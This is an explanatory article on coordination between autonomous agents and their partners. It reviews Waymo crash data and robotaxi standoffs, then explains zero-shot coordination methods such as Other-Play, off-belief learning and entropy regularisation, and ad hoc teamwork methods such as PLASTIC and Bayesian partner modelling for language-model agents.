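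The two results can also both be true. A fleet that stops in unexpected places could have many harmless bumps from behind but few crashes that cause damage or injury. The IIHS study provides little evidence about the bumps, and Goodall's provides little about the serious crashes because he gave up trying to grade crashes by severity.

### How a lower rate can look like a problem

Articles about driverless cars often give the share of crashes in which someone hit the car from behind. The IIHS figures show why that share is misleading.

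| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **All crashes per million miles** | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| **Hit from behind, per million miles** | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| **Hit from behind, number of crashes** | 13 of 64 | 96,452 of 900,509 |
| **Hit from behind, share of all crashes** | 20% | 11% |

Waymo's rate of rear impacts is 40% below the human rate, but its rate for all crashes is 68% below. Rear impacts therefore make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes, even though Waymo's cars have them less often. A car that never caused a crash would be involved only in crashes other people caused, and a large share of those would be rear impacts.

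Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 170.7 million driverless miles up to December 2025. It has separate figures for crashes that set off an airbag and crashes in which someone reported an injury, and the injury figures show the same pattern. Human drivers would be expected to have about 666 injury crashes over those miles, including 102 front-to-back crashes. Waymo had about 120, including 57 front-to-back. That is 44% fewer front-to-back crashes than expected, but they made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 15% of those expected for human drivers. Crashes between vehicles at junctions fell far more, from an expected 262 to 10. Waymo does not report how often its car was the one in front in the front-to-back crashes.

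That contrast has a simple explanation. A careful car can avoid most junction crashes by watching for others and giving way, but it can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. Rear impacts should therefore make up a large share of a cautious car's crashes in human traffic, even if nobody finds its behaviour odd. Goodall's figure of 73% is also a share, and only the rates per mile show whether such crashes are unusually common.

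### Stopping in the wrong place

Individual crash reports can show what the car was doing when the other driver hit it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. All were serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

- 24 while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light
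- 13 while it was moving
- 6 while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle
- 4 after it had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger
- 1 when a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles

Half of these impacts happened at a sign or a light, where a following driver has the most reason to expect a stop, so inattention explains them at least as well as surprise. Some of the drivers may have expected the Waymo to roll through a stop sign as they would have, but the review does not cover this. It also has no matching breakdown for cars driven by humans.

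The cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in those seven months, so the 48 impacts come to at most 0.48 per million miles. This is higher than the IIHS figure of 0.26, but here too the definitions differ. Understanding AI counted every reported injury and included pile-ups. Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes between two vehicles, and they judged a police report unlikely when someone complained of pain but left the scene.

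The review does find mistakes by Waymo, and nearly all involve too much caution. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles steered around it during the next two minutes. Then an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nobody hit the Waymo, so a count of rear impacts would not include this crash.

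One Waymo was standing in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco when another vehicle hit it. Another Waymo had stopped because its software detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In Miami, according to a passenger, a car reached the edge of its permitted area, braked abruptly and blocked a highway ramp diagonally for 45 minutes. Motor1 also reports that a car in Austin stood in the road as an ambulance approached, and that another stopped between railway tracks and the crossing arm.

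The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that a stop can be judged by whether it was lawful or by whether a taxi would have stopped there. The second test depends on convention. Drivers expect taxis to stop briefly in some illegal places but never on a freeway ramp, and a car programmed with only the traffic code will misjudge both. Most of the cases above, though, look more like brittleness than a conflicting convention. The cars met situations their normal rules did not cover, and they stopped because stopping is usually safe.

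The same behaviour occurred on a much larger scale on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of the junction and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could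 cross "more decisively". The cars were unpredictable to the drivers stuck behind them, but this was because a safety procedure did not scale to a large fleet, not because of who the cars had practised with.

Driverless cars have also caused trouble on ordinary days by yielding awkwardly. Inside Autonomous Vehicles describes a study in which Barry Brown and colleagues analysed 18 hours of video of Waymo and Tesla cars, from 70 YouTube clips, to see how the cars handled moments when one road user gives way to another. Brown said the cars were causing traffic jams in San Francisco because they reacted inappropriately to other road users. The clips came from enthusiasts testing the cars, so they can show what such failures look like but not how common they are.

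### What the cars are tuned for

Waymo has described adjusting its cars to drive more like people. SFist (2025), drawing on a San Francisco Chronicle report, wrote in June that Waymos had begun to creep forward at a crosswalk once a pedestrian was nearly across, as impatient human drivers do. David Margines, a Waymo product director, said that assertive driving makes a car more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers. Half a year later, The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quoted another Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, as saying the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy streets.

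These statements by managers describe the finished product. They don't reveal how Waymo trained the underlying software, and they don't rule out practice in simulated traffic, which researchers have used for other driving policies. But neither the crash studies nor Waymo's statements describe a car tuned for roads with only machines on them. The rear-end example is therefore, at most, evidence of behaviour that people fail to predict, not of the effect of machine-only training. Even the failure to predict is inferred from where the cars were standing. Other drivers may be distracted, or may treat a car differently because they can see that it is automated. In one of the 78 serious crashes, an SUV driver cut in front of a Waymo and then backed into it twice, apparently on purpose.

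A minor episode from August 2024 also suggests that Waymo designed its cars with human drivers in mind. Residents near a Waymo car park in San Francisco complained that the cars were honking at night. The company told Business Insider that it had recently programmed them to honk when another vehicle reversed too close. The feature had worked well in the city, but it went off far more often than expected in the car park, where the reversing vehicles were other Waymos.

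### When driverless cars meet each other

Some of the best-known videos of driverless cars in trouble show them failing to coordinate with one another. One from November 2024 shows four Waymos and an Amazon delivery truck, according to Al-Sibai in *Group of Waymos Get Confused, Clog Up San Francisco Street*, though people often describe it as two Waymos that cannot get past each other. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, reports that two of the cars were stuck behind the truck, a third had stopped while trying to pass it from the opposite direction, and the fourth was waiting behind the third. The person who posted the video said that 19 cars were caught in the jam.

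In December 2025 two empty Waymos touched at low speed while turning on a crowded dead-end street and stopped, blocking a third. Waymo's staff had to drive them away manually, Zhou reports. Miami New Times describes a clip from Miami Beach in which two Waymos sat facing each other at a junction until one moved. During the San Francisco power cut, robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult when the system treats every car as independent.

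Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, explain why identical cars are prone to this. Suppose two cars meet on a street with room for only one, and each can go or wait. They succeed if one goes and the other waits. If they run the same deterministic policy and their situations mirror each other, they will always both go or both wait. A copy of oneself is therefore the worst possible partner on the narrow street, although it was the perfect partner in the corridor game, where the walkers only had to choose the same side.

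Choosing at random helps only partly, because if each car independently goes with probability p, the chance that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A fixed rule such as "the car from the right goes first" works only if the other car follows the same rule. Qi and colleagues instead propose that each car keep both options open and lean toward one as it watches the other move. The method amplifies small differences between the two, so even identical cars quickly settle into different roles without exchanging messages.

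Standoffs between Waymos are close to the opposite of the failure that self-play is supposed to cause. Two copies that block each other score poorly in self-play, so training would penalise the deadlock from the start. Real streets are seldom perfectly symmetrical, and with enough practice the cars could learn to use small differences, such as which car is closer to a gap. If Waymo had tuned its cars mainly for traffic among themselves, they should handle these encounters well, so the standoffs are weak evidence that it did not. The evidence is weak because people film the cars that get stuck, and the videos don't show how often two Waymos pass each other without trouble.

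## Zero-shot coordination: removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues (2020) ask which training method designers should agree on beforehand if they build agents separately, for tasks they don't know in advance, and the agents can't practise together. They use the example of self-driving cars. A company can let its own cars practise with each other in simulation, but cars from rival companies may meet for the first time in traffic.

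*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of building agents that succeed with independently trained partners the first time they meet. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that designers may share a learning rule that isn't tied to any particular game, but not a policy. Hu and colleagues also assume that the designers have no common names for actions or observations. One designer's "lever 3" may be another's "lever 7", so a rule such as "pick the lowest number" would not help.

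### The lever game

Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

In self-play, two agents settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1 together. Chance decides which one, because these levers differ only in their labels. Agents from different training runs therefore match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. The tenth lever has no equivalent, so both designers can identify it from its payoff alone. If both train their agents to choose it, the agents' score with their training partners falls from 1 to 0.9, but their average score with each other rises from 0.11 to 0.9.

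The lower payoff makes the game easier. If all ten levers had a payoff of 1, strangers without common labels could match at most one time in ten on average.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds such choices through training. It relies on the *symmetries* of a game, which are ways to relabel its actions, observations and situations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. The two training objectives are:

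- self-play: maximise J(π¹, π²)
- Other-Play: maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ

Here φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the relabelling φ. In practice, training changes only slightly:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent separately.
2. It translates everything the agent observes and does through that agent's relabelling.
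3. The agents play the episode, and the program scores it by the real rules.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy exactly as it would in self-play.

Suppose the current policy has both agents choose "lever 3". The label now refers to a lever drawn at random separately for each agent, so they match one time in nine. Choosing the 0.9 lever always earns 0.9, because no symmetry swaps that lever with another. Choices that depend on arbitrary labels earn little during training, so the algorithm drops them.

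The method can't help when every option has an equivalent. In the passing game, left and right are symmetric, so every policy averages ½ with a relabelled partner.

Hu and colleagues argued that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. Treutlein and colleagues pointed out that this argument assumes Other-Play has only one best policy, and they gave a counterexample with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Two agents that follow the same plan average half a point, but an agent that repeats and one that switches lose half a point on average when paired. Some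 runs of Other-Play learned to repeat and others learned to switch.

Treutlein and colleagues proved that designers can solve this problem by agreeing on a tie-breaking rule. But they were not satisfied with this solution, because an arbitrary rule is the kind of prior agreement that zero-shot coordination should do without. They would let designers share general ideas, such as "repeat what worked", but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

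### Hanabi and the trial with human players

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players. Its 50 cards come in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The players try to build a pile of each colour in order from 1 to 5, and each correct card scores a point, for a maximum of 25.

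On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in the partner's hand. Each hint uses up one of eight shared tokens, which players recover by discarding cards or playing 5s. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three normally scores 0. Because hints are scarce, players do better if a hint has more than its literal meaning, so that "this card is green" might also mean "play it now".

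Other-Play can shuffle the five colours during training because they are interchangeable, but it can't shuffle the ranks, because players must build the piles in order. Hu and colleagues added colour shuffling to the method whose agents had averaged 2.52 points in cross-play, and the average rose to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable, without colour shuffling, raised it to 17.65. Both changes together raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed near 24 throughout.

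Twenty members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts took part in the human trial. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, in random order, and knew nothing about how either worked. Some shuffles of the deck are much harder than others, so two different people played each shuffle, one with each agent.

People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Teams in this trial kept the points they had when they ran out of lives. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffles, tied on two and did worse on three, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004).

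The trial was small, and colour shuffling may not explain the whole difference, because Hu and colleagues trained the Other-Play agent themselves but downloaded the self-play agent from an earlier project. They also had no games between two people for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall from 24 points came from the human players' mistakes.

### Off-belief learning

Shuffling labels removes only some arbitrary conventions. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours doesn't disrupt this convention because every colour hint means the same thing. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead controls what an agent may infer from its partner's actions.

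Another game, about cats and dogs, illustrates the idea. Alice sees which animal is present, but Bob does not. She can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess the animal, which wins or loses 10 points, or end the game and gain half a point. Self-play agents agree on a code for the light and score 10. Half of the pairs learn the opposite code, so agents from different pairs win 10 points about half the time and lose 10 otherwise.

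*Off-belief learning* starts from a fixed reference policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. An agent learning the new policy π₁ interprets everything its partner has already done as if π₀ had chosen it, but plans as if everyone will follow π₁ from now on. If h is what the agent has observed so far, the value of an action a is

Q(a | h) = Σ b₀(s | h) × V(s, a),

where the sum runs over every situation s that the agent might be in. The weight b₀(s | h) is the probability of that situation if all past actions came from π₀. V(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in that situation and following π₁ afterwards. The new policy favours the actions with the highest values.

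In the animal game, an Alice who acted at random would use the light equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it. Since a guess would average 0, he ends the game for half a point. If the barrier is gone, he can see the animal and guess correctly. Alice plans for these responses. She would get 0.5 for using the light, 1 for ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier, so she removes it. All ten training runs learned this solution and scored 5 when paired with each other.

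The split between past and future matters because if Alice also expected Bob to guess at random in the future, removing the barrier would waste 5 points, and she would end the game instead.

Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning has a unique solution for a given π₀ and a given amount of built-in randomness. In self-play, a signal's meaning depends on how the partner uses it, so several conventions can be stable. In off-belief learning, π₀ fixes the meaning in advance. This determines the best last move, which determines the best move before it, and so on back to the start.

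The proof covers games in which players take turns. When players act at the same time, as in the passing game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either side. Designers can avoid this by pretending that one player moves first, but the result may depend on which player they choose.

In Hanabi, the first policy, called level 1, treats a green hint only as information about colour. With almost no conventions, it averages 20.92 points with its training partner and 20.85 with agents from other training runs. Training can then continue with level 1 as the new reference policy. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner gives useful hints, so it can infer more from them. By level 4, the scores are 24.10 and 23.76.

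### Strong entropy regularisation

Off-belief learning requires a separate model of the hidden cards and several rounds of training. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, get similar results in Hanabi by changing one number in a standard training method.

The *entropy* of a policy measures how random its choices are. If π(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a). It is 0 when the agent always does the same thing and highest when all actions are equally likely. Training methods often add a small bonus for entropy, scaled by a coefficient α.

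Forkel and colleagues proved that when the bonus's weight α is above some threshold, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetric actions alike. The bonus alone would favour a single policy, the completely random one. When it is strong enough, the training objective has one peak instead of a separate peak for each convention. The resulting policy acts too randomly to score well, but it still gives somewhat higher probability to better actions, so after training they make the agent always choose its most probable action.

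With α = 0.01, the two-player agents averaged 24.51 points with their training partners and 15.45 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. With α = 0.05, the averages were 24.48 and 24.45. The cross-play score rose even more with three players, from 3.57 to 24.28.

The proof applies to an idealised form of training with exact, infinitely small steps and a separate table entry for every history. Forkel and colleagues withdrew an extension to ordinary noisy training after finding a mistake, though they still expect the extension to hold. Other training settings also affect cross-play in practice. When they made training rely more heavily on the agent's own estimates of future reward, the cross-play score at α = 0.05 fell from 24.48 to 7.94, while the self-play score hardly changed.

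Treating symmetric actions alike also doesn't guarantee that a method will learn to choose well. Suppose two players each choose one of three options and score only if they match. The first two options pay 3 and the third pays 2. Strangers should choose the third and score 2 every time. But when both players act almost at random, every option is about equally likely to match, so the ones that pay 3 score more on average. The method learns to favour the first two equally and averages 1.5. By the same reasoning, it would fail in the lever game by learning to avoid the 0.9 lever.

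A similar problem appears if the penalty for removing the barrier in the animal game is 8 points instead of 5. Removing it could still earn 2 points, more than the 1 point for ending the game. But Alice can't rely on a nearly random Bob to use what he sees, so she learns to end the game. In Yokai, a cooperative memory game, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only by making agents so random that they no longer learned to play well.

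### From machine strangers to people

Researchers studying zero-shot coordination use independent training as a stand-in for independent human reasoning, but agents from separate runs still share a training method that people do not. Hu and colleagues (2021) tested how their agents might coordinate with people by pairing them with a bot that had learned from online games to imitate human players.

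| Average score in two-player Hanabi | With training partner | With other runs | With human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| **Other-Play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 4 scores highest and self-play lowest with both kinds of unfamiliar partner. Other-Play beats level 1 by about a point in cross-play but scores five points below it with the human-imitating bot.

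The way Other-Play agents give hints probably explains much of this. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), they tend to name a card's rank to tell the partner to play it, and the partner often does so without knowing its colour. Shuffling the colours makes colour hints less useful as a code but doesn't affect rank hints, so agents from separate runs learn the same habit and agree with each other for a reason unrelated to how people play. Other-Play agents averaged only 4.05 points with a bot trained to rely on colour hints. Level 4 agents used colour and rank about equally, much as people do.

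The self-play agent in the human trial also shows that a high score with other agents does not guarantee a high score with people. It averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but 9.15 with people.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stronger human proxies from more than 100,000 two-player games, all from an online community that follows a shared system called the H-group conventions. Across 1,000 games with these proxies, off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points, Other-Play 13.91 and self-play 10.16. The proxies averaged 22.76 with each other. Off-belief learning also beat an agent trained to play with a model of human players, which scored 19.41, though that model learned from only 1,858 games. Other-Play's median was 19, well above its mean, so it did well in many games and failed completely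 in others.

Agents from different runs can also coordinate almost perfectly with each other but poorly with a partner that uses human conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) reports that high-entropy agents averaged 24.43 points when paired across seeds but 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players.

Good cross-play scores therefore can't replace tests with people. Even here, the only human participants were the 20 club members. Programs stood in for people in the rest of the evidence, and those results depend on which human habits each program reproduces.

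### Objections and replies

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries. Hanabi's colours are clearly interchangeable, but few real tasks come with such a list. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) partly addresses this with an algorithm that learns transformations, which can include more than simple relabelling. In Hanabi, agents trained with 11 such transformations averaged 23.59 points when the transformations were applied to their policies. Forkel and colleagues caution that the learned symmetries are approximate and that the algorithm may miss some. Off-belief learning and strong entropy regularisation need no list, but each has drawbacks. Off-belief learning needs a simulator that can start from imagined situations, and in Forkel and colleagues' tests a six-level run took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 40 for a high-entropy run.

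A deeper objection is that people rely on many conventions that are arbitrary but shared, and a method that removes arbitrary choices removes these too. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes more generally that agents built to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who use them. In the passing game, a robot that tosses a coin avoids an arbitrary choice, but a robot that keeps right does better with people who mostly keep right.

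People also coordinate through labels that have no effect on the payoffs. For example, many people think of the same few places when asked where they would meet a friend they had lost in New York. Treutlein and colleagues say they deliberately leave out such outside knowledge to study what strangers can achieve from the structure of the task alone. This makes sense for a new task that has no convention yet. But on a road where everyone already keeps right, the designer should tell the agent which side to use.

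The third objection is that zero-shot methods can be too cautious. Chirra and colleagues write that these methods tend to *under-coordinate*, meaning that they adopt fixed strategies and don't support forming conventions with new partners during play. When the fixed strategy is a safe, low-scoring action, the partners miss out on a better convention they could have formed. In the animal game, removing the barrier is the right choice for strangers who play once, because it earns a guaranteed 5 points while an unexplained signal averages at most half a point. But if they play ten rounds and see the animal after each one, removing the barrier every time earns only 50 points. If Alice instead uses the light consistently and Bob is willing to guess, his first guess averages 0 points, but he learns the code from the result and they earn 90 points over the other nine rounds.

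In principle, zero-shot coordination doesn't require agents to be so rigid. In the two-round lever game, the best policies use a lucky match in the first round to coordinate in the second. Treutlein and colleagues note that good zero-shot policies often form conventions within an episode like this. So far, the training methods have rarely produced such policies in harder tasks. Gessler and colleagues designed kitchens where no fixed policy can succeed with strangers, so partners have to work out a convention as they cook. In two of these kitchens, Other-Play agents averaged 121 and 175 points with their training partners, but −3 and −11 with agents from other training runs.

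## Ad hoc teamwork: adapting to an unknown partner during play

An agent that doesn't know its partner's habits in advance can still watch the partner and adjust. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed this as a challenge for the field. In its example, a cyclist is badly hurt in a foreign park and several strangers run to help. They need to call an ambulance, check the cyclist's breathing and look for a doctor. The strangers all have the same goal, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some don't share a language.

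*Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of building one agent that joins unfamiliar teammates and adapts to them without prior agreement. The designer controls only that agent. The teammates may be old programs that nobody can change any more, robots from another company, or people.

### Measuring a newcomer

Stone and colleagues propose comparing two candidate agents by swapping each into existing teams. The tester needs a pool of possible teammates, each of which can reach some minimum score as part of a team.

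1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team from the pool that should reach the minimum score on it.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Record the team's score with the first candidate in the empty place, then with the second.
5. Repeat, and add up each candidate's scores.

Because both candidates fill the same gap, the difference between their totals shows how much more one adds to a team than the other. The procedure doesn't compare either candidate with the member who left, but a tester can make that comparison by entering a copy of that member as a candidate.

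Whether adapting helps depends on the pool of partners. Suppose a robot plays the passing game ten times with each partner, scoring a point whenever both keep to the same side. Half the partners always keep left and the rest always keep right. A robot that always keeps right averages 5 points, while one that picks a side at random and then copies its partner's last choice averages 9.5. If every partner keeps right, the first robot scores 10 and the copier still averages 9.5, so adapting lowers the average by half a point.

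Zero-shot coordination starts from different assumptions:

| | Zero-shot coordination | Ad hoc teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| **The partner** | Trained independently for the same shared reward, often by the same general method | Anyone able to contribute to the task |
| **Learning during play** | Not required, since agents should succeed at first meeting | Allowed, and often necessary |
| **Success** | High cross-play scores among the agents a method produces | A high score for one agent across a pool of teammates |

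The boundary between ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination is loose. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. In ad hoc teamwork, a teammate may also have its own goals, like a footballer with a bonus for scoring, as long as they don't conflict with the team's. In practice, methods such as Other-Play prepare an agent before it meets its partner, while ad hoc methods use part of the interaction to work out who the partner is.

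### A library of partner types

Many ad hoc methods assume that a new partner will behave like one of a limited number of *types*. A well-known example is PLASTIC, which Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe in *Making Friends on the Fly*. It works as follows:

1. Before the meeting, the agent builds a library from its experience with past teammates, from types that experts wrote by hand, or from both.
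2. It gives each type a starting probability, usually the same for all.
3. It chooses an action that suits its current belief about the partner.
4. It observes what the partner does and raises the probability of the types that predicted it.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the task ends.

PLASTIC has two versions. PLASTIC–Model stores a prediction of how each type of teammate behaves. To choose an action, it simulates many possible continuations of the task, drawing a type for each simulation according to its current belief. PLASTIC–Policy stores an approximate best response to each past team and plays the one for the team it considers most probable. This version suits tasks that are too complicated to simulate well, but it needs a response for every mixture of teammates, and seven types with three teammates give 84 mixtures.

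A kitchen example shows how the belief changes. Type A fetches onions first 80% of the time, and type B does so 20% of the time and otherwise starts with dishes. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's probability by the chance it gave to what the partner actually did, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

P(type | action) ∝ P(action | type) × P(type).

The odds start at 1 to 1. Each time the partner fetches onions first, the odds in favour of type A grow by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After two such observations they are 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. The agent can then leave the onions to its partner and handle the dishes.

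Bayes' rule is harsh on imperfect models. If a partner does something that a stored type never does, that type's probability drops to zero for good, even if it predicted everything else correctly. Barrett and colleagues therefore multiply each probability by

1 − η × [1 − P(action | type)],

where η is at most 0.5. With η = 0.5, an onion-first observation multiplies type A by 0.9 and type B by 0.6. Two of them raise the belief in A to only 69%, and it takes seven in a row to pass 94%.

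Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC–Model in a pursuit game, in which four predators have to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid. The teammates were programs written by 29 students, who were asked only to catch the prey quickly. The agent's library held four hand-written teammate types, none of which was a student's program. Its teams caught the prey 13.36 times per 500 steps, compared with 9.97 when the agent copied its teammates' behaviour. An agent with only roughly correct models can therefore help a team more than another regular member would.

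PLASTIC–Policy was tested in simulated football with seven possible teams, all of which it had practised with. After five attacks of at most 50 seconds each, it ranked the right team first 90% of the time. A simpler learner tried out the stored responses and counted goals. In the version with one teammate, it needed 1,750 attacks to match a single policy trained with all seven teams. It learned slowly because goals are rare and partly due to luck, whereas every movement a teammate makes is evidence of its type. But recognising the team added only a few goals. The single policy scored in 38.2% of attacks, and the goal-counting learner eventually reached 41.8%.

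### A person who fits no type

The probabilities show which stored type fits the person best, but not whether any type fits well. Suppose a person fetches onions first half the time. If the first two observations agree, which happens half the time, Bayes' rule will make the agent 94% sure of a type that doesn't match the person.

The agent can catch this by separately checking whether the partner's behavior fits what a type predicts. In 20 observations, type A should fetch onions first about 16 times, and there is only about a 0.3% chance that it would do so ten times or fewer. If the partner's behavior fits this poorly, the agent can stop relying on its library and act cautiously while it learns more.

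An agent may not need to learn about a new teammate from scratch. Barrett and colleagues combined 100 steps of watching a new teammate with a large record of earlier teammates. The resulting model worked better than one built from the 100 steps alone, and ten steps did about as well as 100. But the earlier experience has to be relevant. Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, reports that a method that combines policies from a library without identifying the partner's type does well if the library contains some useful skill, but can struggle otherwise.

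It is unclear how large a library of partner types would have to be to cover the ways people play. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the teammates in research on ad hoc teamwork have mostly been simple hand-written programs or trained policies that no longer change.

### A person who changes strategy

PLASTIC assumes that teammates may react to what the agent does but don't learn or change their habits. But a person who has been fetching onions may take over the dishes. After ten onion-first observations, the odds under Bayes' rule are about a million to one in favour of type A, and the agent needs ten contrary observations to return to even odds.

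One remedy is for the agent to assume that its partner may switch types. If it assumes a 5% chance of a switch between observations, two contrary observations in a row bring its belief that the partner is type A below 50%, however long the earlier streak. But the agent also reacts more strongly to a single odd action.

An agent may notice that its partner's behaviour has changed and still fail to adapt. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies agents controlled by a large language model, a program trained to predict text. The model chooses a skill, such as chopping or washing up, and simpler code carries it out over many steps. For example, the agent may recognise that its partner has started washing up but continue washing up itself.

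BayesBeliefAgent uses a separate program to estimate which skill the partner is currently using, by comparing the partner's recent moves with the moves each skill would produce. If the moves contradict an estimate that had been stable and confident, the agent interrupts its own skill and prompts the language model for a new plan.

Goel and colleagues tested BayesBeliefAgent in three kitchens with 12 artificial partners that preferred different jobs. In the most open kitchen, it identified the partner's skill correctly 79% of the time, about as often as ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent (78%). But even when its estimate was right, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable skill in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent.

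The team also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. These are the average scores in the open kitchen with partners that preferred plating and washing:

| How the agent used its belief about the partner | Score |
|---|---|
| **Not at all** | 1,080 |
| **Only as information for the language model** | 1,190 |
| **Only to decide when to interrupt** | 1,405 |
| **Both** | 1,533 |

The standard deviations were above 400, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Replanning every ten steps scored 1,490, about the same as the full method, but required 43 new plans per episode instead of two.

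Agents trained by reinforcement learning still did better in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a dish alone, BayesBeliefAgent barely scored. Goel and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Two partners who adapt at once

Adaptation can itself cause coordination failures, as when two people meeting in a corridor keep copying each other's last choice. *ConventionPlay* traces a related problem to training. An agent whose practice partners all stick to one convention learns only to follow. It will then follow a partner into a poor convention even if the partner could have switched to a better one, and two such agents may each wait for the other to commit.

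The proposed solution is to train the agent with some partners that follow a single convention and others that can switch between some, but not all, of the possible conventions. The agent can't tell at first which conventions a new partner can use, so it learns to try a good one and adopt the partner's if the partner doesn't follow. When paired with artificial partners that could use several conventions, it scored higher than earlier methods.

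Leading a partner can also mean teaching it. Stone and colleagues describe two agents who take turns choosing among three slot machines and share the winnings. The expert knows how well each machine pays and can use any of them. The novice can use only the two worse ones, and always picks whichever has paid best so far. The pair sometimes earns more if the expert gives up a turn on the best machine to show the novice which of the other two to use. To work out when to do this, the expert must know exactly how the novice learns, and designers seldom know that about a person.

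### A mistake too costly to learn from

In a kitchen, a wrong guess about the partner wastes a few seconds. Suppose instead the right response earns 20 points, the wrong one loses 400 and waiting earns nothing. If the agent is 94% sure that its partner is type A (odds of 16 to 1), acting on that belief has an expected value of (16 × 20 − 1 × 400)/17, or about −4.7 points, so it should wait. If a third observation also points to type A, the odds rise to 64 to 1 and the expected value to about 13.5 points, so the agent should act.

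PLASTIC–Policy would not wait in either case, because it plays the response to the most probable type however large the possible loss. PLASTIC–Model can take that loss into account if its simulations include it, but the calculation is only as accurate as the stored types. Always waiting leads to under-coordination.

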